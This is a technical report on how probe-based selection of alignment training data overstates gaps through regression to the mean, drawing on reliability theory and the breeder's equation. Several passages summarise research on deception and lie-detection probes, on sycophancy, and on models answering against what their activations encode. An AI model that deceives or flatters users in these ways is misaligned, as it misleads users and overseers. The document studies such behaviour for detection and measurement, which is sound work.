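# Selection bias in alignment training data chosen for the largest probe-measured gaps

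## How probes are used to choose alignment training data

Alignment training follows a language model's initial training on large amounts of text and aims to make the model behave as its developers intend, for instance truthfully or without abuse. Developers often have many more candidate examples than they want to use. Some methods choose among them with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The developers score each candidate with the probe, compute a gap between two readings, rank the candidates by that gap and train on those with the largest gaps.

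Every probe-measured gap contains some error. An example can rank near the top because its true gap is large or because error inflated the measurement, and often for both reasons. The largest measured gaps therefore tend to be larger than the true gaps. Statisticians call this regression to the mean (values picked for being extreme are usually less extreme when measured again) and the winner's curse (the estimate for whatever ranked first is, on average, too high).

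### Activations and probes

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, often a few thousand of them. These numbers are the activations. A probe turns them into a single score for a property such as truthfulness. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the formula for a simple and common design, which averages over the n tokens of a text:

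score = (1/n) · Σⱼ w·xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the list of activations for token j at one chosen layer, and w is an equally long list of weights. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and a text scores higher the further its average activation lies along that direction. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as classifiers made by prompting a full language model, with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. This makes it practical to rank a very large pool.

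A probe's weights are learned from labelled examples. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained a probe to detect toxic language in Gemma-3-1B, a small open model. They had the model respond to 500 toxic internet comments and averaged its activations over the tokens of each response. A separate text classifier labelled each response as toxic or not. They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no label, to the averaged activations. They repeated this for each of the model's 34 layers and kept layer 20, where the probe did best on validation data.

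### Supervised fine-tuning and preference pairs

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts that are each paired with one response. It adjusts the model's parameters to make that response more probable.

A preference pair holds a prompt with two responses, one preferred and one rejected. Developers used to train on such pairs in two stages, first fitting a separate reward model that predicts which response people like and then using reinforcement learning to raise the reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, trains on the pairs directly. For a prompt x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, it minimizes

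loss = −log σ( β·log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β·log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen reference model (usually a copy from before DPO), σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the reference. Each update makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get more weight.

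A probe's measured gap can determine whether a pair enters the training set and which response counts as preferred. The DPO loss in this form has no term for how much better the preferred response is, so it treats pairs with large and small gaps by the same rule.

### The selection procedure

Put together, the procedure has six steps.

1. Train a probe on labelled examples of the property.
2. Run the model on every candidate and score its activations with the probe.
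3. Compute a gap for each candidate and rank the pool by it.
4. Keep the top fraction.
5. Train the model on what remains, by supervised fine-tuning or DPO.
6. Evaluate the trained model and compare it with the original.

Wehner and Fritz ranked responses within each prompt instead of ranking prompts against each other. For each of 10,000 prompts, they sampled five responses, took the one with the lowest probe toxicity score as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected, and ran DPO on part of the resulting pairs. Choosing the lowest and highest of five scores selects for a large gap, even though this step drops no prompts. In a single training run, the share of toxic responses on 100 new prompts fell from 23% to 14%. With pairs chosen by the text classifier instead of the probe, it fell to 11%.

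*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes a version for supervised fine-tuning. The researchers sampled ten texts per subject from a model, for example ten biographies of one person, split them into individual claims, and deleted those that a truthfulness probe marked as false. To keep training texts equally long across experimental conditions, they also ranked the remaining claims by the probe's confidence and took only the top ones. A language model then merged these into new training texts. The ranking step is the same as in gap-based selection, except that the score is a single probe reading.

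In both experiments, the same classifier labelled the probe's training data and graded the finished model. If that classifier has a consistent quirk, the probe can learn it, the selection can favour it and the evaluation can count it as improvement.

### What the gap compares

One kind of gap is the difference between the probability a probe assigns to an answer and the probability the model itself gives it. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the question "Is Sting a police officer?", to which a language model gave "yes" a high probability while a probe on its activations favoured "no". If the model gives "yes" 80% and the probe gives it only 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. In the two older models the paper studied, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, most disagreements arose where the probe or the model was uncertain, so a gap does not necessarily mean that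 the model is lying.

Gaps of this kind can be large. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a score ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one. Across three open models, a probe's scores beat the best score based on the model's output probabilities by a relative 40% on average, ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found a more extreme case in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises, and half did. The model answered YES every time, yet a probe scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one in 96% of possible pairings. Most of the gap came from a constant lean towards YES in the model's output, and correcting one threshold raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. Because the stated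 answer never varied, ranking these cases by the gap would mean ranking them by the probe alone.

Training can also create such a gap. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false answers. Afterward, a truthfulness probe separated false answers of that kind from true ones less clearly, but the model still preferred the true answer in multiple-choice questions. The gap was larger when the training answers were more false.

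The projection difference compares two responses to the same prompt, the one in the training data and the one the model would write itself. Write y for the training response, y′ for the model's own response, a(x,y) for the average activations when the model processes prompt x with response y, and v for the probe's direction. The gap is

v·[a(x,y) − a(x,y′)]

Suppose each text has only two activations, with v = (0.6, 0.8), a(x,y) = (3, 4) and a(x,y′) = (2, 1). The training response projects to 0.6·3 + 0.8·4 = 5 and the model's own response to 0.6·2 + 0.8·1 = 2, so the gap is 3. If v represents flattery, the training response is more flattering than what the model already writes, and training on it should make the model more flattering. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula as a rough approximation to a training example's effect on the property. It also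 tests a shortcut, v·a(x,y), which leaves out the model's own response. The shortcut took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with 142 for the full difference, because the model doesn't have to generate a response. However, it gives a very flattering example a high score even if the model would have written much the same thing.

For preference pairs, the natural gap is the probe's reading of the preferred response minus its reading of the rejected one. If a truthfulness probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the gap is 0.7. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) describes this calculation, for a linear probe, as a score of each reply "computed twice and subtracted". How informative the gap is depends on the property being probed. Kirin trained a linear probe to recognize which of two replies a person had preferred, and it was right on 61.5% of 8,000 held-out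 pairs, where chance is 50%.

Developers also compute this kind of difference from scores that are not based on activations, and it is then called a reward gap. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) reports that a judge model scored several responses to each prompt for the LLM-jp-4 models. The developers paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest and discarded helpfulness pairs whose scores differed by less than 2 points. A judge's scores also contain error, so the selection problem is not limited to probes.

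### Training on the top, removing it or rewriting it

Developers can train on the top-ranked examples if the property is desirable, or remove them if it is undesirable. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses a concept score to filter data in this second way before DPO. Developers can also keep the prompts and change the responses or, with preference pairs, swap the two labels, as researchers did with the 30,000 top-ranked pairs in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*.

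The choice of intervention can matter as much as the ranking. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They ranked fine-tuning examples by influence functions, which estimate how the model's behaviour would change if one example counted slightly more in training. They then intervened on a selected 2.5% of the data, and on randomly chosen examples as a control. Doubling the weight of the selected examples or deleting them had unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their responses changed the behaviour consistently, and by more than rewriting random examples did. A ranking that looks useless under one intervention may therefore still have identified examples that influence the behaviour.

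When a probe overstates an example's gap, a developer who trains on that example wastes part of the training run on data that teaches little of the intended property, while a developer who removes it loses a harmless example.

### Measured gap, true gap and error

The simplest model of the situation has one line:

measured gap = true gap + error

The true gap is the difference the probe is meant to measure. The developer sees only the sum of the true gap and the measurement error. Here are five invented examples in which the errors average zero.

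| Example | True gap | Error | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.8 | +0.1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.6 | +0.7 | 1.3 |
| D | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| E | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Example C has the largest measured gap, 1.3, which is more than twice its true gap. Example A has the largest true gap but ranks third by measured gap. The measurements are right on average across all five examples, but a developer who keeps only the top-ranked example gets a measured gap that is far too high.

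These errors make the effect easy to see, but the reasoning does not depend on them. If the errors are independent and each is equally likely to be positive or negative, an example is more likely to rank first when its error is positive. So when it does rank first, its error is more often positive than negative. The effect is strongest when the true gaps are all equal, because the largest error then decides which example ranks first. That error is negative only if all five errors are, which happens once in 32 times, so the top example's gap is overstated 31 times in 32. When the true gaps differ by much more than the errors, the true gaps decide the order, and the chance of overstatement falls towards one half.

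The rest of this report uses a larger example, in which a developer measures a gap for each of 100,000 candidates and chooses the 1,000 largest, the top 1%. The developer standardizes the measured gaps by subtracting the pool's average from each and dividing by the standard deviation, so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A gap of 0 is therefore an average gap and does not necessarily mean that the two readings agree. If the measured gaps follow a normal distribution, the cut-off is about 2.33 and the chosen 1,000 average about 2.67. These numbers are illustrative, and real pools can be smaller, more skewed or full of near-duplicates.

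How much of the average gap of 2.67 among the chosen 1,000 is error? If the developer trains on them and then measures the model's improvement, does choosing them this way bias the measured gain?

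## What a measured gap contains besides the true gap

The reliability of the measured gaps is the share of their variance that comes from true gaps. The lower it is, the more of the chosen examples' average gap of 2.67 is error, and the more the chosen gaps shrink when a developer measures them again. A developer can estimate reliability by measuring everything twice and comparing the results, but this misses any error that occurs both times.

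### Redrawn and frozen error

Redrawn error changes when the developer repeats the measurement, for instance because the model writes a different response. Frozen error stays the same every time the same probe reads the same text. If a truthfulness probe gives long sentences higher scores, for example, it will overrate the same long sentence by the same amount on every reading. The simple model of a measured gap then has three parts:

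measured gap = true gap + frozen error + redrawn error

Suppose the developer measures every candidate twice, with newly sampled responses the second time, and correlates the two sets of gaps. Redrawn error lowers this correlation because it differs between the rounds. Frozen error raises it, just as true gaps do. Write T, F and R for the variances of the true gaps, the frozen errors and the redrawn errors, and assume that the three are uncorrelated. Then

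correlation between rounds = (T + F) / (T + F + R)

reliability = T / (T + F + R)

The correlation between repeats is always at least as high as the reliability, and it is higher whenever there is any frozen error, meaning error that stays the same across repeats.

In the running example, the measured gaps have a variance of 1. If true gaps contribute 0.5 of this, frozen error 0.2 and redrawn error 0.3, the two rounds correlate at 0.7, although the reliability is only 0.5. If the developer averages each gap over four sampled responses, the redrawn variance falls to 0.075. The correlation between rounds then rises to 0.90, but the reliability rises only to 0.65, and averaging over more responses cannot raise it above 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

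Preference pairs are an extreme case because both texts are fixed, so the probe gives the same gap on every reading, apart from tiny numerical differences. Repeated readings therefore agree almost perfectly however bad the probe is, and even a probe with random weights would pass a test based on that agreement.

In reliability theory, which psychologists developed, a person's true score is the average over many independent measurements. *How We Should Measure "Change"* (Cronbach and Furby, 1970) uses this definition, which counts an error that never changes as part of the true score. The true gap here excludes that error. The paper's formulas carry over to probes, but the result is still an upper bound unless the repeated measurements also vary whatever causes the unchanging error.

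### Where the errors come from

The table sorts the main sources of error by what happens when a developer repeats a measurement with the same probe and prompt.

| Source of error | Kind | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The response the model happens to sample | Redrawn | Sampling another response |
| Prompt wording | Frozen, as long as the developer keeps one template | Rewording the prompt |
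| Choice of layer and token | Frozen | Reading other layers or tokens |
| Finite sample that trained the probe | Frozen | Training another probe on different examples |
| Confounds the probe has learned | Frozen | Training data that separate the confound from the property |
| Unfamiliar text | Frozen | Adding such text to the probe's training data |

Sampled answers can vary a lot. In an experiment in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 language models answered three questionnaire items twice, with identical prompts. The two answers matched exactly in 70.5% of cases and correlated at 0.55. Each model's average over another 35 repeated items was much steadier, correlating at 0.92 between the two rounds. The 0.55 figure is the better guide for ranking individual examples, because that relies on single measurements. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes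 the model pick the most probable token at each step, reduces the variation but doesn't eliminate it. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), rounding differences and unannounced model updates can still change the output.

A new response also changes part of the probe's error. If the probe scores a particular phrase too high, that error disappears when the phrase does, but if it scores everything on the prompt's topic too high, the error remains in every response.

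Prompt wording affects both what the model answers and what its activations contain. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) measured how difficult each multiple-choice question was for each language model, using 16 combinations of instruction wording and answer order. With a single combination, the reliability of that measurement was at most 0.65. A developer who scores a whole pool with one template will not observe this variation.

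Earlier turns in a conversation can also affect the measured gap. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models secretly choose one of ten numbers and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, they asked in a separate copy of the conversation which number the model had chosen. At temperature 0, GPT-4o changed its answer in 43% of turns. The gap between such an answer and a probe's reading would depend on when in the conversation the developer measured it.

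The layer where a probe works best on familiar data may not be the best layer for other data. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that probes trained and tested on responses written under instructions to deceive were always right at all five layers tested, which gives no reason to prefer one layer. But probes trained on the prompts containing those instructions and tested on spontaneous deception had an accuracy of 50% at layer 20, which is chance, and 87% at layer 35.

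Other choices can have larger effects. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes trained with different combinations of settings. The pair of honest and deceptive instructions used to produce the training activations explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance. The layer explained 2.7%, though the paper compared only three layers, and the choice of tokens explained 0.6%. These figures describe differences between whole probes, so they don't show how much an individual example's gap would change.

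A probe's direction also depends on which examples it was trained on. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes how much concept scores vary when researchers retrain the underlying classifiers on different examples. In one experiment with nonlinear classifiers and film reviews, the variance was close to a/N + b, where N is the number of examples per set. At one layer of a BERT language model, a was 0.372 and b was 0.004. At another layer, they were 0.235 and 0.037. Going from 100 to 1,000 examples would cut the variance from about 0.008 to 0.004 at the first layer, but only from 0.039 to 0.037 at the second, because more examples reduce only a/N and b makes up most of the variance there.

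Confounds are features that correlate with the property in the probe's training data but aren't part of it. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) describes a severe case in data for detecting hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. Four of the six datasets studied put both the correct and the false answer in the prompt. On one of them, HaluEval, a simple measure of text similarity that used no activations reached an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe can do just as well on such data by detecting the same differences in wording.

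Hussain and Kantarcioglu also tested 22 methods on datasets without this flaw. On HaluBench, two kinds of probe trained on labelled examples reached about 0.91, so some probes pick up more than wording. On RAGTruth, where models answer from supplied documents, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

Probes often lose accuracy on unfamiliar text. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a linear probe trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe was right 82% of the time on new questions from the same set but 54% of the time on other datasets. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to about 70%. The variety of datasets mattered more than the amount of data, since an average of ten examples per dataset was enough.

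In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained whole language models to recognize their own lies. The detectors reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the types of lie they had trained on, but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types. They were not linear probes, but they show how good results on familiar types of data can hide failure on new types. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports a similar problem for probes, whose effectiveness varies because the direction for a trait such as assertiveness changes when a prompt gives the model another persona.

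### Whether a gap indicates deception

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, the 2023 study of GPT2-XL and GPT-J mentioned earlier, Liu and colleagues divided the disagreements between probes and model answers into three categories:

- **Confabulation:** the model's answer is confident and wrong, while the probe is uncertain.
- **Deception:** the probe is confidently right and the answer confidently wrong. They used the word without claiming that the model had any intention to deceive.
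- **Heterogeneity:** the probe is more accurate on some inputs and the model's answer on others.

Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. On two of the three datasets, BoolQ and SciQ, the model's answer and the probe rarely contradicted each other confidently, and cases where only the answer was right were nearly as common as cases where only the probe was. Combining the two could therefore be more accurate than using either alone. On SciQ, GPT-J's answers were 84.1% accurate, the probe was 88.6% accurate, and a weighted average of their probabilities was 90.5% accurate.

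Only the third dataset, CREAK, contained a substantial number of cases in the deception category, and it also contained many where the probe was wrong. GPT-J's answers on CREAK were right 50.4% of the time, which is what guessing would achieve, and Liu and colleagues thought a better prompt might change the pattern considerably. Gap-based selection favors confident contradictions because they produce the largest gaps. In this study, they were the least common kind of disagreement on most of the data, and where they were common, the probe was often wrong.

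The two models are now old, but recent work gives further reasons for caution. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies truth probes trained only on contexts where the model answers honestly. There, the correct answer and the model's answer always match, so the training data cannot determine which one the probe should follow. When the model lies, the two answers differ. In the paper's experiments, such probes still followed the truth at middle layers but reversed at later ones, and they did not rank the model's actual lies consistently. The paper recommends training on both honest and deceptive contexts where labelled examples exist.

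A probe may also read activations that have little influence on the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a deception probe on Gemma-2-9B. The paper breaks the activations down into many separate features and ranks them first by how closely they align with the probe, then by how strongly they affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists share 12 features, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of what the probe read did not drive the answer.

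Even deciding which examples count as lies is difficult. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 responses from eight families of models. They asked a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and treated a contradictory answer as a possible lie. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with access to the correct answers, about 25% of the labels changed. For self-sycophancy, where a model favours statements that it believes to be its own, 46% changed.

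Redrawn error in the answers caused part of the problem. A hint about the user's opinion sometimes changed an answer at random, in either direction, but the original labels counted every change towards the user as sycophancy. If 12% of answers move towards the user's opinion and 8% move away from it, random variation could account for 8 of the 12 percentage points. Training a probe on such labels turns redrawn error into frozen error, because a random change in one answer affects the probe's weights and so every later reading. The second round of labels was also imperfect. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on all ten of the sycophancy examples they compared, but on only six of ten in the category for games.

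### The reliability of a difference

A gap is the difference between two readings, and a difference is often less reliable than the readings. Psychologists met this problem when they measured progress by subtracting students' test scores before a course from their scores after it. Cronbach and Furby built on papers that Frederic Lord published between 1956 and 1963 and noted that the mathematics applies to any two measures on a common scale.

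Suppose that both readings have a variance of 1, that their reliabilities are ρ₁ and ρ₂, and that they correlate at r. If their errors are independent, the correlation comes entirely from the true values. The difference then has a total variance of 2 − 2r, of which ρ₁ + ρ₂ − 2r comes from true differences. Dividing the second by the first gives

reliability of the gap = (average reliability − r) / (1 − r)

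Two readings that each have a reliability of 0.8 and correlate at 0.6 give a gap with a reliability of (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. This is the value that the running example uses. Subtraction removes what the two readings have in common but not their separate errors. The more the readings have in common, the larger the share of error in what remains:

| Correlation between two readings of reliability 0.8 | Reliability of the gap |
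|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0 |

The difference between two reliable scores can be much less reliable than either score. The Stroop task measures how much people slow down when they name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. In *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents*, the reaction times had reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.93, but the scores derived from their differences had reliabilities of only 0.02 to 0.25. Two responses to the same prompt also share a topic and often a style, so a probe that scores single texts reliably can still give unreliable gaps.

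Psychologists disagreed about what this result meant for gain scores. Cronbach and Furby concluded that such scores are rarely useful. Williams and Zimmerman, in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?* (1996), replied that critics had relied on unfavourable assumptions, especially equal variances. If one reading in the example has twice the standard deviation of the other, the reliability of the gap rises from 0.5 to 0.62. If the stated answer never varies, as with the small model that always answered YES, the gap is exactly as reliable as the probe.

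The formula also underestimates reliability when the two readings share errors. If the same probe reads both responses in a preference pair and overrates medical text by 0.3, both readings of a medical pair are 0.3 too high and the gap is unaffected. Cronbach and Furby call such readings "linked". Suppose half of each reading's error variance in the example is shared. The observed correlation then rises from 0.6 to 0.7, and the formula gives a reliability of 0.33. But the variance of the true differences is still 0.4 and that of the measured differences is now only 0.6, so the actual reliability is 0.67.

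Subtracting one reading from another cancels only the errors that affect both equally. If a probe overrates long responses and the preferred response is longer, the error stays in the gap. Errors are also less likely to cancel in the gap between a probe's reading and the model's stated probability, because the two come from different methods.

Errors shared between repeated measurements of the same gap have the opposite effect. *Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) explains that they can look like a stable property of whatever is being measured and make the reliability seem higher than it is. For the same reason, the formula gives only an upper bound if the 0.8 for each reading comes from repeating the same measurement.

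### Estimating reliability in practice

A developer can estimate reliability on a random sample of the pool, without measuring all 100,000 candidates again. The simplest step, where the gap involves a sampled response, is to draw several responses per candidate and compute a gap from each. Li and Ni use the intraclass correlation, which compares how much candidates differ from one another with how much repeats of the same candidate differ. For two repeats it is

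(B − W) / (B + W)

where B is the mean square between candidates (twice the variance of their two-repeat averages) and W is the mean square within them (the average variance between repeats of one candidate). If B is 1.7 and W is 0.3, the result is 0.7. This is the upper bound for a gap based on one response. If the developer ranks candidates by the average of two responses, the matching figure is 1 − W/B, or 0.82.

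The developer can expose some of the frozen error by splitting the probe's labelled examples into two halves, training a probe on each and comparing the gaps they give. The comparison reveals error due to the finite training sample. It also reveals some confounds if the halves come from different datasets, use different instructions or have different labellers. It does not reveal mistakes that both probes learn from flaws the two halves share.

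It is best to give each probe its own newly sampled response. Li and Ni found that two scores of how hard images are to classify had errors that correlated at 0.28 when both came from the same training run. Correlated errors like these make two measurements agree more than they should. To separate the sources of error, the developer can have several probes read several responses to each prompt and calculate how much variance each source contributes. Rocha and colleagues describe how to use this approach, called generalizability theory, to decide where more measurements would help most.

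Only a comparison with independent ground truth can reveal the frozen errors that all the probes share. For this comparison, people can grade the truthfulness of both responses in a few hundred randomly chosen pairs, on the same scale as the probe. If the graded gap rises by 0.5 on average for every 1-point rise in the measured gap, the reliability is about 0.5, as long as the measurement errors are unrelated to the true gaps. Random mistakes by the graders make this slope less precise but do not bias it. The graders' judgements must be independent of the labels used to train the probe, or both may contain the same errors.

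Correlating the grades with the measured gaps is riskier. Random errors in the grades lower the correlation, and the standard correction divides it by the square root of the product of the two estimated reliabilities. Li and Ni applied this correction to two difficulty scores within each of 100 image classes, with about 500 images per class and two training runs. For 70 classes, the corrected correlation was above 1 in absolute value, which is impossible for a true correlation. Some estimated reliabilities were close to zero, and dividing by them produced enormous numbers.

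A comparison with ground truth also shows where the errors are. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check science answers against lists of required points. It was wrong in 4.7% of its verdicts, nearly always because it accepted a point that was missing. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. Reliability figures calculated without ground truth did not reveal these errors. One common measure of internal consistency was 0.52 for both Claude's verdicts and perfectly correct ones.

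The figure also depends on the examples being measured. In Zhu's simulations, a judge with the same error rate scored between 0.01 and 0.68 on that measure, depending on how much the quality of the answers varied. A probe's gaps will likewise be less reliable in a pool where the true gaps are all similar, even if the errors are no larger. A developer who has already filtered the pool, or who moves to a new one, needs to estimate the figure again.

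No study appears to have reported the reliability of probe-measured gaps for individual examples. Li and Ni come closest, but they studied other scores derived from models. The reliability of 0.5 in the running example is therefore an assumption, and the value in a real pool could be much higher or lower.

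## How far the largest gaps shrink when measured again

An extreme measured gap contains, on average, a fixed share of error, and the reliability determines that share. Suppose the true gaps and the errors both follow normal distributions, are independent of each other, and the errors average zero. Then, for any example in the pool,

expected true gap = pool mean + reliability × (measured gap − pool mean)

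At a reliability of 0.5, an example that measures 2 standard deviations above the pool mean has an expected true gap only 1 standard deviation above it. This follows from Kelley's formula, which psychologists use for test scores. Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, writes the formula as a weighted average, (1 − reliability) × pool mean + reliability × measured score. The best guess for every example is the pool mean if the reliability is 0, because the measurement then carries no information, and the measured gap if the reliability is 1.

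### Why the expected true gap is smaller

An example with true gap t and error e has measured gap d = t + e, where t and d are distances from the pool mean. If T is the variance of the true gaps and E is the total variance of the errors, both frozen and redrawn, then the reliability ρ is T / (T + E), as in the previous section.

Now take the quantity t − ρd, which is what remains of the true gap after subtracting the formula's guess. Its covariance with d is

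T − ρ(T + E) = 0

Jointly normal quantities with zero covariance are independent, so the remainder averages zero at every value of d. The average of t among examples with measured distance d is therefore ρd.

The same algebra shows how far individual examples scatter around that average. The variance of the remainder is ρ(1 − ρ) times the variance of the measured gaps, which matches the error of estimation that Brennan gives. In the running example, the measured gaps have a variance of 1 and the reliability is 0.5, so the standard deviation of the remainder is 0.5. An example with a measured gap of 2.67 has an expected true gap of 1.33, and in 95% of such cases the true gap lies between about 0.35 and 2.3.

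A measured gap of 2.67 could be a true gap of 2.67 with no error, or a true gap of 1.33 plus an equal error. When the true gaps and the errors each have a variance of 0.5, the even split is about 35 times as likely, because a very rare true gap is less likely than a fairly rare true gap combined with a fairly rare error.

All of this is consistent with the assumption that the measurements are right on average. Examples with a true gap of 1.33 would have measured gaps that average 1.33. But the developer sees only measured gaps, and examples with a measured gap of 1.33 have true gaps that average 0.67. Brennan stresses that the line predicting true scores from measured ones is not the inverse of the line predicting measured scores from true ones. The first has a slope equal to the reliability, and the second has a slope of 1. That is why the slope of human-graded gaps against measured ones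 gave the reliability in the previous section.

### The breeder's equation

Selection picks a group, and the formula carries over to groups directly. Averaging it over all the chosen examples gives

mean true distance = reliability × mean measured distance

Animal and plant breeders have used this result for most of a century under the name of the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

The selection differential S is how far the selected parents' average exceeds the whole population's average. The response R is how far their offspring's average exceeds it. The heritability h² takes the place of reliability. Suppose a flock of sheep averages 4 kg of wool, the farmer breeds only from animals that average 5 kg, and the heritability is 0.4. The next generation should average 4.4 kg, because the parents' extra wool came partly from their genes and partly from luck in their feed and health, and the lambs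 inherit only the genes.

*Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter on selection, derives the equation as above, by averaging a straight-line prediction for individual offspring over the selected parents. The chapter finds elements of the equation in Karl Pearson's work of 1903 and credits Jay Lush with popularizing it in 1937. Lush explained to breeders that the improvement would be only a fraction of the selection differential. In the passage that Lohmann Breeders' *Jay Lush* reproduces, that fraction is the additive genetic variance (roughly, the part that parents reliably pass on) divided by the total variance. Reliability is defined as the same fraction, with the variance of the true gaps in place of the genetic variance.

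Frozen error has a parallel in breeding. The simple form of the equation assumes that parents and offspring share no environmental effects. If both graze the same rich pasture, the lambs will also grow heavy fleeces, and the farmer will overestimate the genetic improvement. A second reading by the same probe can mislead a developer in the same way, because it may repeat the error in the first. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies the equation to language models that rewrite their own instructions.

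### The top 1% of 100,000 candidates

To use the equation, a developer needs the mean measured gap of the chosen group. For a normal distribution this depends only on the share chosen, and breeders look it up in tables of "selection intensity". Groen Kennisnet's *Appendix*, from a Dutch agricultural knowledge site, lists 2.665 standard deviations for the top 1%, 1.755 for the top 10% and 3.960 for the top 0.01%. Multiplying by the reliability gives the mean true gaps:

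| Chosen from 100,000 | Mean measured gap | Mean true gap, reliability 0.2 | Reliability 0.5 | Reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% (10,000 examples) | 1.755 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 1.40 |
| Top 1% (1,000 examples) | 2.665 | 0.53 | 1.33 | 2.13 |
| Top 0.01% (10 examples) | 3.960 | 0.79 | 1.98 | 3.17 |

At a reliability of 0.5, the 1,000 chosen examples have a mean true gap of 1.33, so half of their mean measured gap is error. At a reliability of 0.2, error makes up four fifths of the mean measured gap.

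The same proportion holds in the probe's own units if the developer measures from the pool mean. Suppose the gaps are differences between two probabilities, with a pool mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The top 1% then have a mean measured gap of 0.63, which is 0.53 above the pool mean. Half of that distance is 0.27, so their mean true gap is about 0.37. Halving 0.63 would give 0.32, which is too low because the pool mean contains no selection error.

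A stricter cutoff increases the average error in the chosen gaps, but the error remains the same proportion of the measured gap throughout each column of the table. At a reliability of 0.5, the mean overstatement is 0.88 for the top 10%, 1.33 for the top 1% and 1.98 for the ten highest-ranked examples. The mean true gap grows by the same amount, so a developer who wants large true gaps still gains from a stricter cutoff, but only half as much as the measured gaps suggest. The proportion is constant under the normal model, but it can be far from constant when the errors have heavier tails than the true gaps, as the next section discusses.

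### What a second measurement would find

A second measurement does not necessarily bring the average down to the mean true gap. In the previous section's split, true gaps contribute 0.5 of the variance, frozen error 0.2 and redrawn error 0.3. If the developer samples new responses for the 1,000 chosen examples and reads them with the same probe, only the redrawn error changes. The new average is the original 2.67 multiplied by the correlation between rounds (0.7) instead of the reliability (0.5), or about 1.87. The developer might conclude from this drop of 0.80 that the excess is gone, although 0.53 of frozen error remains. For preference pairs, whose texts are fixed, the average would not fall at all.

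If the average gap drops, it drops only once. A third reading, with yet another set of responses, would also average about 1.87. The developer used only the first reading to choose examples, so only that reading has the bias from redrawn error. The pool as a whole does not become less extreme either. Its top 1% in the second round again averages about 2.67, but with a correlation of 0.7, only about 270 of the original 1,000 examples would be in it.

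The lowest-ranked examples have mostly negative errors, so they rise towards the average when measured again. This effect can make them appear to "improve" without any training.

### Which examples make the cut

An average overstated by a factor of two might suggest that the selection has failed. It hasn't, at least in this model. Nearly all the chosen examples have true gaps above the pool average, even though many of them don't belong to the truly largest 1%. The following figures come from the same normal model, for the top 1% by measured gap:

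| Reliability | Chosen examples with a true gap below the pool average | Chosen examples that belong to the truly largest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 27% |
| 0.8 | almost none | 53% |

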